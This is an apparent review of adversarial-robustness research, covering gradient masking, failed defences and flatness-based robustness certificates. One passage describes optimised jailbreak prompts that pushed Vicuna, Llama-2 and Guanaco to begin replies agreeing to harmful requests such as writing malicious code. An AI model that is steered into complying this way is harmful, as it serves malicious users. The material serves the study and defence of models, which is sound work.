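Gradient masking can develop partway through training. Vivek and Babu trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples and plotted its loss surface at two stages. After 4,000 updates the surface had no sharp curvature, and FGSM raised the loss almost as much as PGD did. The logits for FGSM examples and multi-step examples began to diverge after about 8,000 updates. After 60,000 updates the surface bent sharply near the image, and PGD raised the loss far more than FGSM did. A network trained on PGD examples had a smooth surface at both stages.

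Vivek and Babu also plotted the average loss against the size of the FGSM perturbation. The loss rose steadily for the PGD-trained network but not for the FGSM-trained one. This curve takes less computation than a surface plot and covers many images instead of one.

Wong and colleagues nevertheless found that single-step training could produce robust networks if each attack began with a random step and used a small step size, and if training stopped early. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, call this result surprising because earlier networks trained in a similar way had failed against multi-step attacks.

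Early stopping matters because training can fail abruptly. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under PGD may drop to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random first step does not reliably prevent it. It also occurs in "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the adversarial examples. Stopping early avoids the collapse but leaves a network less robust than it could be. Catastrophic overfitting is also why Qin and colleagues' networks had a large γ and no robustness after training with one or two PGD steps.

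The paper's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is 0 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. In the one-pixel example, the gradient over 15/16 of the budget has the opposite sign from the gradient at the image, so the average penalty is 1.875.

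Unlike CURE, GradAlign ignores the length of the gradients. Doubling the loss everywhere would quadruple CURE's penalty and leave GradAlign's unchanged. The surface can therefore be steep, as long as the gradient's direction changes little near each input. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting and narrowed the gap to PGD training, but it slowed training because updating the weights requires differentiating through a gradient.

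Changing the loss can make the plot of a network that masks its gradients look smoother. Sriramanan and colleagues plotted an FGSM-trained network twice along the same two directions. The first plot used the margin between the highest wrong-class probability and the correct-class probability. The second added 25 times the squared distance between the network's output probabilities on the clean and perturbed images, and its surface was smoother. Their attack starts with such a term and gradually reduces its weight to zero, so it finishes on the original surface. The added term gives the attacker a better loss to climb, but the network is equally fragile in both plots.

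### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is a defence that trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. It seemed to work on ImageNet, where Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack was targeted, meaning it tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class.

Engstrom and colleagues first ran the original evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, and accuracy fell significantly. Their own version ran for up to 1,000 steps and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

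Their plots help explain the original accuracy figure. Around some images, the loss was lower and bumpier than in an undefended network. PGD needed more steps to raise the loss on this surface, but at 16/255 both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but replied that the numbers in their paper came from different, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore applies to the released network.

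Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more versions of the idea. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different clean images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither needs adversarial examples in training. These are accuracies on 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 76.5/255:

| Training | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
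|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial, half the images | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial, half the images, with pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial, all images | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial, all images, with pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

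The two fast methods gave almost no protection. Adversarial logit pairing still gave protection, but it improved on adversarial training by only 1.7 points when half the training images were adversarial, and did 2.3 points worse when all of them were.

Results on other data sets were also mixed. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, a network trained with adversarial logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy, 3.4 points more than the best network without it. On Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The accuracy of a released Tiny ImageNet model fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the remaining gains were real or whether the distorted loss surface was still hindering their attack.

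Plots of the loss along two random directions still showed distortions, including surfaces with many local maxima. Random axes can therefore reveal roughness that extends in most directions, although they usually miss the few directions of highest curvature.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", gives the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, makes a prediction from each of several layers, and combines these predictions with an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then uses the third-highest score for each class.

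Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss of this randomised defence in three ways to find out why attacks had trouble with it. The large spikes came from the randomness, but a significant local minimum remained without it. The plots suggested that an attacker should average the gradient over random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Averaging was only part of the solution. These are accuracies on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with each row after plain PGD adding to the one before:

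| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Examples made with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| EOT | 27.5% |
| Loss based on logits, more steps and more averaging | 11.3% |

The plots showed that the loss surface was hard to climb, but not that CrossMax was a major cause. Zhang and colleagues identified CrossMax's role by changing parts of the defence and attacking it again. Replacing CrossMax while generating adversarial examples lowered accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, while the first use of expectation over transformation (EOT) lowered it by 5.1. On CIFAR-100, the combined attacks reduced accuracy to 13.6%, from 47.9% under AutoAttack.

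A separate test showed that the original attack was too weak. The test replaces the network's final layer with a new one, trained so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, which an adequate attack should always find. The original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also made a mistake in the first version of their evaluation. Each stage of their multi-stage attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a perturbation could be as large as k · 8/255, and some were ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. The corrected attacks still leave only about 11% accuracy, and the corrected report adds results from a second group that had tested the defence independently. To avoid repeating the mistake, Zhang and colleagues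 saved the final images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

### Smooth plots as evidence against gradient masking

Guesmi and Shafique use a smooth loss plot to support their claim that DRIFT, their recent defence based on random filters, does not mask gradients. The plot covers only a tiny area along two random directions, but it could still reveal some faults. If the defence rounded pixel values, the surface would have steps or flat patches, and if it handled the randomness incorrectly, the surface would be noisy.

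DRIFT trains its filters so that their gradients point in different directions. Each point on the plot averages over 128 random draws, which hides these differences. The plot is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker who averages over only a few draws will find a useful direction.

Guesmi and Shafique also compared the computed gradient with the measured change in loss over a tiny step, to check whether the gradient is numerically correct at the image. The median gradient length was 1.67, so the slope along a random direction in a 224 by 224 image should typically be about 1.67/388, or 0.004. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the step size. This is at least as large as the expected slope, so it doesn't show that the gradient is accurate, although they describe the mismatch as small.

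Their attacks are more informative. With a ViT-B/16 transformer and PGD, accuracy depended strongly on how many random draws the attacker averaged at each step:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

The main results for DRIFT use 5 draws, which is the weakest setting in the table. At 4/255 and 8/255, accuracy was still falling by about 6 points between 10 and 20 draws, so the true robustness is probably lower than any of these figures. (Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 draws against "Ensemble everything everywhere".)

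A simpler attack may also work against DRIFT. Guesmi and Shafique say that DRIFT applies one of four filters at random each time it classifies an image. If so, an attacker can compute the gradient through each filter and average all four exactly. Five random draws would miss at least one filter about 77% of the time. An attacker can't compute an exact average this way for *DIGN* (2026), a later defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image, because the noise can take infinitely many values.

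In other tests by Guesmi and Shafique, AutoAttack with EOT left four networks with 48% to 55% accuracy at 4/255. The gradient-free Square Attack left 77% to 81%, but they list it among attacks where the attacker doesn't know about the defence. No independent re-evaluation of DRIFT appears to have been published.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) makes a more limited argument from plots. It studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to remove the adversarial perturbation. One compression model, CRDR, has adjustable realism. At high realism, it replaces detail lost in compression, such as leaf texture, with plausible detail. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy after 400 steps of PGD was 19.2% with high realism and 7.7% with low realism.

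The loss surfaces were spiky at both levels of realism, with a standard deviation of 0.316 for high realism and 0.334 for low, compared with 0.054 for the undefended classifier. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism does not add gradient masking, so the extra robustness must be real. The similar surfaces are consistent with that conclusion, but standard deviation is a poor measure of spikiness, since even a smooth ramp from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29. Their attack results are better evidence, because high realism stayed more robust than low realism under nearly all of the adaptive attacks on CRDR.

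In a study from June 2026, a flatter surface turned out to be misleading. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a class, sometimes at random, and training reinforces the choice only if it is correct. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies for a six-layer network:

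| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD examples made on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The attacks seem to use different budgets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Reinforcement learning gave a large advantage under PGD but almost none under the other attacks.

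The loss surface was flatter after reinforcement learning, both along the attack direction and along a perpendicular one. During PGD, however, the cosine between successive gradients was about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary network, so the attack kept reversing direction even though the surface looked flat. Zou and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples remain and are only harder to find with gradients, and they don't offer the plot as evidence of true robustness.

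### Smooth or bumpy, robust or fragile

A surface can look smooth or bumpy whether or not the network is robust:

| Surface | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Vivek and Babu's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network | Engstrom and colleagues' undefended ImageNet network, roughly 0% at 16/255 |
| Bumpy | Possibly Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST network with adversarial logit pairing, 88.9% | The released ImageNet network with adversarial logit pairing, 0.6% |

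The undefended network is the simplest counterexample to the idea that a smooth loss surface implies robustness. Its loss rises smoothly but steeply, which makes it easy to attack. The example of a network that is robust despite a bumpy loss surface is less certain, because a better attack might still reduce the 88.9%. Such a network is possible in principle, though, since the bumps can be too small to change any prediction.

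A loss surface may be completely flat around an image that is easy to attack. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks without any defence to decide whether a bubble on a ballot was marked. The softmax of one network, a ResNet-20, saturated, and the gradient was exactly zero for all 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles they tested. With two classes and 32-bit numbers, this requires the logits to differ by about 100. They restored useful gradients with a loss based on the difference between the logits.

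Bumps and flat areas in a loss plot are therefore mainly evidence about how reliable the attack is. If a plot shows them, a gradient attack has probably overestimated the network's robustness. A smooth slope removes one reason to distrust the attack, but the attack still has to be run to test the network's robustness.

### Tests that a plot cannot replace

Evaluators have several ways to check whether an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

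- Run more steps until accuracy stops falling. With the high-realism version of CRDR, accuracy at 4/255 was 36.1% after 10 steps of PGD, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. Most of the error in the first figure would have been invisible without the longer runs.
- Start from many random points. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, a single start will almost certainly miss it, 100 starts will find it about 10% of the time, and 10,000 starts will almost always find it. Mosbach and colleagues found images on which PGD succeeded only from a few good starting points.
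- Transfer examples from other networks. Zou and colleagues also combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The resulting network had 46.9% accuracy on PGD examples made with its own gradients, but only 22.6% on examples made on an adversarially trained network without reinforcement learning. The lower figure is the better estimate of its robustness at that budget.
- Try attacks that don't use gradients. Square Attack exposed the weakness of Zou and colleagues' network, but failure of such an attack proves little. SPSA left 54.1% accuracy on the logit-squeezing network for MNIST, while PGD with many restarts left 5.0%.
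- Increase the budget until the attack must succeed. With no limit, an attacker can replace a blank ballot bubble with a marked one, so accuracy should reach zero. Standard attacks on some of the ballot networks failed even then. The 55.8% for reinforcement learning should have raised the same suspicion, because the Euclidean budget of 7 allowed a change of about 32 brightness steps to every pixel value.
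- Design an attack for the particular defence. Hyperprior, another compression model that Räber and colleagues tested, kept 77.8% accuracy after 400 steps of PGD at 16/255. Replacing its gradient with random noise gave 76.6%, so the gradient was no more useful than noise. Räber and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradients instead. Accuracy fell to 1.0%, even at the smaller budget of 4/255.

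## Attempts to compute robustness from local geometry

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, so researchers have tried to compute a safe distance from the geometry around an image. Certificates based on proven bounds on slope and curvature do this, but they guarantee almost nothing for deep networks with ordinary training. Two other proposals use quantities that are easier to obtain. One samples gradients around the image, and the other uses the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights.

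### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It estimates how far an image x can move before the network's answer could change, starting from the slope certificate. Let g be the logit gap between the predicted class and some other class, and let L be the greatest length of g's gradient within a distance R of x. Any change to x shorter than both g(x)/L and R leaves the gap positive.

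Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network, so Weng and colleagues estimate it:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the image and compute the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep only the greatest gradient length, and repeat until there are 500 of these maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
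4. Divide g(x) by the estimate. If the result is larger than R, use R instead.

Step 3 relies on extreme value theory, which shows that the maxima of large random samples can approach only three families of distributions. Of these, only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit. If the logit gap is 3, the largest sampled gradient norm is 9.6 and the fitted distribution has an upper limit of 10, the score is 3/10 = 0.3.

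The score takes far more computation than an attack. For one image, it takes 512,000 gradients per wrong class, or 4.6 million for all nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10, while 20-step PGD takes 20. But the score doesn't depend on any particular attack.

Weng and colleagues compared it with the average size of the adversarial perturbations that the C&W attack found. These are Euclidean distances for CIFAR-10:

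| Network | C&W attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| Convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Convolutional, defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| Convolutional, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The attack and the score rank the three convolutional networks in the same order. But the network with one hidden layer has by far the highest score, even though the attack needed a larger change to fool the distilled network.

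A lower bound cannot exceed the distance to a known adversarial example, but CLEVER scores sometimes do. For the network with one hidden layer, the C&W attack targeting the second most likely class found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.262, while the average CLEVER score was 0.599. On ImageNet, the score was too high for 15% to 25% of images with Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and for at most 4% with ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues describe the excess for Inception-v3 as fairly small. These percentages include only errors that one attack could reveal, so the true rates may be higher.

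One likely reason is that nearly all the samples fall much farther from the input than the adversarial examples do. Weng and colleagues set R to 5 and describe drawing the points uniformly. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of the volume of a ball of radius 5 lies more than 4.99 from its centre, so nearly every sampled gradient comes from that far away, while the adversarial examples are about 0.2 away. Weng and colleagues used a statistical test to confirm a good fit to the sampled maxima, but there could still be steeper places that the sampling never reaches.

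### Gradient masking and the reply

CLEVER depends on gradients, so gradient masking can make its score wrong, just as it can make an attack fail. Ian Goodfellow demonstrated this with a staircase function in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. Stored images already contain only such values, so its outputs for them stay the same. But its output is constant between steps, so every sampled gradient is zero and the score takes its maximum value, R, however fragile the network is.

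The theory behind CLEVER excludes discontinuous functions, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. A sample of 512,000 random CIFAR-10 images contains about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps cover one part in 10¹¹ of the range, the chance that any of these values lies on a ramp is 1.6%. Rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect by accident, for example when sigmoid units saturate, and the user then gets a high score without any warning.

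Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score avoids softmax saturation by using logits, and that random sampling is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients around the image. For the staircase, they noted that CLEVER is meant for designers, who know how their network processes its input. A designer can apply the rounding as usual but ignore it when computing the gradient, because the rounded image is close to the original. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

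They tested it on an ImageNet DenseNet with two transformations that mask gradients, and neither made the network look more robust. For the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 when the colours were cut to 3 bits per channel, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

This answers the staircase example but not the objection about silent failures. BPDA works only if the user knows which part of the network masks the gradient and has a good substitute for that part. Finding it is much of the work of designing an adaptive attack, and the score was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

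The reply also added curvature to CLEVER. The second-order score uses the same formula as the curvature certificates but estimates the curvature bound from samples. On a CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, it was higher than the original score for 82% of images when the target was the most likely wrong class. With a random target, it was higher for only 24%, and the average score was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original. This pattern follows from the formula. When the gap is small, the second-order score depends mostly on the slope at the image, which is at most L. When the gap is large, the score grows only with the square root of the gap.

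Rescaling the logits does not change the CLEVER score, which is an advantage over measures based on the curvature of the loss. Multiplying all the logits by 100, for example, multiplies both g and L by 100, and the two factors cancel.

### Relative sharpness

The measure that Walter and colleagues studied in 2025 needs no sampling. They split the network into a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a last layer that multiplies these features by a weight matrix w to give the logits. Relative sharpness is the squared size of w times the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the loss's Hessian with respect to w. For cross-entropy and a single image, it has a simple form:

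κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

One forward pass gives all three factors. Layer rescaling doesn't affect their product.

The last factor depends only on the network's confidence. With ten classes, it is 0.9 when all the probabilities are equal. If the top class has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the factor is 0.19. If the top probability rises to 0.999, the factor falls to 0.002, about 94 times smaller. A network can therefore appear much flatter at an image because it is more confident, even if its features respond to perturbations as before.

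In a ReLU network, the softmax is the source of the curvature at almost every point, so if the curvature vanishes at the output, it vanishes in all earlier layers too. Walter and colleagues prove this, but their proof doesn't cover transformers, because attention can add curvature.

To link κ to robustness, they follow a perturbation through the network:

1. If the input moves by δ and the feature extractor's slope is at most L, the features move by at most Lδ.
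2. If the features have length at least r, this is a relative change of at most Δ = Lδ/r. Some relative change of the same size in the weights w has the same effect on the logits.
3. Expanding the loss around w gives a slope term of at most Δ‖w‖‖∇ℓ‖, where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to w, a curvature term of at most ½Δ²κ, and a remainder that depends on third derivatives.

They then drop the slope term, on the grounds that the network is at a minimum of the loss. With k classes and d features, this leaves

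ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) ≤ δ²L²κ / (2r²) + δ³kdL⁶ / (24r³)

From this they conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness. Even if κ is zero, the cubic term limits the distance over which the loss can rise by at most c to

(r/L²) · (24c / kd)^⅓

For inputs scaled to length 1 or less, 10 classes, 512 features, r = L = 1 and c = 0.59, the limit is 0.14. If L is 10, it falls to 0.0014. The feature extractor's slope therefore matters much more than the flatness of the last layer, and it is the part that is hard to bound. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

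Their general formula for the radius contradicts this limit. It grows without bound as κ approaches zero, and one of its terms even grows with L. The derivation in the appendix divides the terms of a cubic equation by different coefficients, an algebra error separate from the dropped slope term.

### Confidence as a cause of flatness

A two-class example separates confidence from robustness. Let m be the logit margin and multiply all the logits by s, so that the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢᵐ). Its curvature with respect to m is s²q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the correct class. These are the values at four margins:

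| Margin m | Curvature, s = 1 | Curvature, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.105 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.2 (barely correct) | 0.25 | 10.5 |
| 0 (decision boundary) | 0.25 | 25 |
| −2 (wrong) | 0.105 | 0.0000002 |

Scaling the logits by 10 makes the loss surface about 500,000 times less curved at a margin of 2. But it doesn't change any prediction, and the boundary is still at a margin of 0, so an attacker has to change the image by exactly as much as before. Scaling also makes the surface more curved near the boundary, by a factor of 100 at the boundary itself and 42 at an image that is barely correct. A scaled network is therefore flatter only at images it classifies confidently.

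The same effect applies in weight space. Scaling w by s increases ‖w‖² by a factor of s², but Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) falls exponentially once the network is confident, so κ approaches zero. Walter and colleagues extend this result to many other sharpness scores. (Their condition is slightly too broad, since a constant score also meets it, but the argument works for scores that multiply a power of the curvature by a power of the weights' size.)

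Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, reached a similar conclusion in a different setting. They take n evenly spaced training points between −1 and 1 and give them any labels at all, even random ones. They then construct a small ReLU network whose output is +G or −G at each point, matching its label. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian in weight space is at most of the order of

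(n²G + 1) · e⁻ᴳ

which can be as small as one likes if G is large enough. The network has then memorised arbitrary labels at an almost perfectly flat minimum. Under squared loss this can't happen, because all solutions that fit noisy labels exactly are sharp. This difference matters for Ma and Ying's argument from flat weights to small input gradients, which also assumes squared loss.

Qiao and Wang study generalisation, but their construction is also relevant to robustness. With 101 points spaced 0.02 apart and alternating labels, the network's output is almost linear between neighbouring points, so its predicted label changes about 0.01 from every training point. This distance is the same however large G is and however flat the minimum becomes.

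### Wider basins around the same images

Walter and colleagues experimented with logit scaling by multiplying the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. Unlike retraining with SAM, this changes the sharpness without changing the learned features. They tracked the loss during a 25-step PGD attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.025, about a seventieth of the Euclidean length that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The main results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which kept 90.33% accuracy under this weak attack.

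With larger factors, the loss stayed nearly constant over a longer part of the attack and then rose suddenly. Walter and colleagues call the level part a basin. In the two-class example, the loss first exceeds 0.1 at a margin of 2.25 for s = 1 and 0.045 for s = 50. The basin grows until it almost reaches the decision boundary, which doesn't move.

Walter and colleagues define an adversarial example as a small perturbation that raises the loss by more than a chosen amount. Scaling made the network more robust to small perturbations by this definition, but had no effect by the usual one, which requires the perturbation to cause a wrong answer.

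In the unscaled network, basin width varied between images and was strongly related to κ at the clean image. The relation was weaker on CIFAR-100. An adversarially trained ResNet, tested with an attack budget 20 times larger, showed the same trend from image to image. Comparing curvature between the two networks is misleading, because the adversarially trained network had basins about 20 times wider but slightly higher curvature, at about 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher curvature mainly to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks.

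An extreme version of the experiment produced gradient masking. Under 10-step PGD at 8/255, the original ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy. Multiplying its last-layer weights by 100 raised this to 93%, the same as on clean images. Adversarial examples made on the original network still fooled the scaled one 100% of the time, because the two networks make the same predictions.

PGD failed here because saturation had removed the loss's slope as well as its curvature. The paper explains the failure by saying that a gradient attack cannot succeed without curvature, but a linear loss has no curvature and is the easiest kind to attack.

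### The uncanny valley

The formula for κ doesn't contain the correct class, so a network that is confidently wrong looks as flat as one that is confidently right. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) first observed this by measuring κ after every step of a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell to almost zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. The pattern was the same for four architectures. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a very flat one.

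The later paper attributes the peak to the decision boundary. With two classes, Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 0.002 when the correct class has a probability of 0.999, rises to 0.5 at the boundary, and returns to 0.002 when the wrong class has a probability of 0.999. The shape of the curve therefore follows from the formula. The experiment also shows that ordinary attacks push images far enough for the network to become confidently wrong.

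Walter and colleagues' statement that gradients nearly vanish in the valley is true of the network's probabilities but not of the loss for the correct class. In the two-class example with s = 10, the curvature at a margin of −2 is about 0.0000002, but the slope has a magnitude of about 10, the steepest it can be. By the definitions used so far, this surface is both smooth and steep. PGD stops raising the loss because it has used up its budget.

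Adversarial training moves the valley further away. The 2024 paper trained WideResNet-28-4 networks with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Under a 20-step attack at 12/255, networks trained with small budgets behaved like ordinary ones, except that sharpness peaked later. In networks trained with budgets above 5/255, the attack stayed in sharp regions, but a 50-step attack at 24/255 reached flat ones. Low sharpness therefore partly reflects how far an attack has gone past the boundary.

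Walter and colleagues suggest using κ to detect adversarial examples. In a preliminary test, a single threshold on κ separated clean images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the threshold can evade it by stopping between the peak and the valley, where κ falls back through the range typical of clean images and the model already misclassifies the image.

The effect was weaker in language models. The 2024 paper tested attacks on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B using 100 harmful requests. An automated search changed each prompt over 100 rounds to make the model begin its reply with a set phrase, such as one agreeing to write malicious code. For Vicuna, average sharpness rose and then slowly fell. This pattern was weaker for Guanaco, and the prompts for Llama 2 stayed in fairly sharp regions. Every model had some individual prompts for which sharpness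 rose and then fell. The paper suggests that text attacks are weaker because prompts consist of discrete tokens, and that stronger attacks would find flatter regions.

These curves aren't directly comparable with the image results. The language models' loss measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen reply, so a successful attack lowers it. A flat region would mean that the model confidently gives that reply.

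### The missing slope term

In September 2026, Vicente Opazo showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that Walter and colleagues' certificate is invalid because it wrongly omits the slope term. The average gradient over the training set is zero at a minimum of the training loss, but the certificate applies to individual examples, whose gradients can still be large and cancel each other out.

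Opazo's counterexample has three training points, all with the input x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The model has one weight for each class, and its best fit gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, which the weights (0, log 2) achieve. At these weights, each example with label 1 pulls the logit difference up with a strength of 1/3 and the example with label 0 pulls it down with a strength of 2/3, so the pulls add up to zero even though none of them is zero.

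Now move the input from 1 to 0.99. For an example with label 1, the slope of the loss with respect to x is 0.231 in size, so the loss should rise by about 0.0023. The actual rise is 0.00232. The published bound allows only 0.000011, over 210 times less:

- The sharpness κ is (log 2)² · 1² · (1 − 4/9 − 1/9) = 0.214.
- With δ = 0.01 and r = 0.99, the quadratic term is 0.0000109.
- The cubic term adds less than 0.0000001.

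The network still correctly outputs label 1 at x = 0.99, but the claimed limit on the loss fails. Such failures aren't rare. Cross-entropy has no finite minimum for a single example with non-zero features, so the slope term is never exactly zero, and for small enough changes any non-zero slope outweighs the quadratic and cubic terms.

The second problem Opazo found is that the sharpness score κ depends on more than the function the network computes. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the logits equally, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities but can change κ. In the example, the weights (10, 10 + log 2) give the same probabilities as (0, log 2), but ‖w‖² and therefore κ are about 446 times larger. This alone doesn't make the certificate unsafe, since a larger κ gives a smaller radius.

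Subtracting the average row of w from every row corrects for the shift and gives the smallest possible score. In five trained CIFAR-10 ResNets, the raw score began 10% to 12% above this minimum, and weight decay brought it closer. The shift is therefore a modest problem for networks as people usually store them, although a common convention that sets one class's weights to zero doubles the score on average.

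### The corrected bound

Opazo also derived a valid bound. Let h be the features of an image, g the gradient of its loss with respect to them, and D the greatest distance between the weight rows of any two classes. For every change v to the features,

ℓ(h + v) − ℓ(h) ≤ ‖g‖‖v‖ + (D²/8)‖v‖²

This is the quadratic formula, with D²/4 as a proven upper bound on the curvature everywhere. Shifting all the rows does not change g or D. If the loss in the three-point example may rise by at most 0.0001, the corrected radius is 0.00043, almost exactly the true distance. The published bound gave 0.0299, which is about 69 times too large.

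To find out how much the missing term matters in trained networks, Opazo took 2,048 test images and five CIFAR-10 ResNets. The features moved in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, by a fixed fraction of their length:

| Relative change | Loss rose more than the curvature term allows | Median ratio of slope term to curvature term | Median ratio of corrected bound to actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
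| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The corrected bound held in all 71,680 tests, but it became loose as the changes grew. When the loss was allowed to rise by 0.1, the radius based on curvature alone was too large in 24% of cases. These tests leave out the published bound's cubic term, so they measure how much the missing slope matters but don't test the full certificate.

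The corrected bound applies only to features. A certificate for images also requires a proven limit on the slope of the feature extractor, which is the difficult part for deep networks.

The corrected radius also depends on confidence. In the two-class example, with the margin as the only feature, an image with a margin of 2 is at distance 2 from the boundary. The certified distance is 1.70 for s = 1 and 0.24 for s = 10, so scaling up the logits weakens the guarantee but makes κ look better. Both certified distances are valid because the curvature limit includes the sharp region at the boundary.

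Walter and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and its abstract still states that flatness implies local robustness. No reply to Opazo or corrected version appears to have been published. The counterexample refutes the certificate, so there is no longer a proof that low relative sharpness guarantees a safe radius of a given size. It doesn't affect the formula for κ, the scaling experiments or the measurements along attack paths. The observation of low-curvature regions where networks are confidently wrong also doesn't depend on the bound.

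### A bound from noisy weights

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, take a different route from weights to inputs. They add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a model's weights and measure its average safety score p, where 1 means that every response is safe. A standard result called randomised smoothing then limits the damage from any further weight change of length D. The average score of the noisy model stays at or above

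Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result makes no local approximation, so there is no slope term to forget.

To apply the bound to prompts, Chen and colleagues note that replacing one token with another has the same effect as changing that token's entry in the embedding table, the model's first layer. D is then the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, they established a score of at least 0.9 on harmful requests with σ = 0.003. If a particular prompt has this score, the bound guarantees a score above 0.5 only when D is less than 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038.

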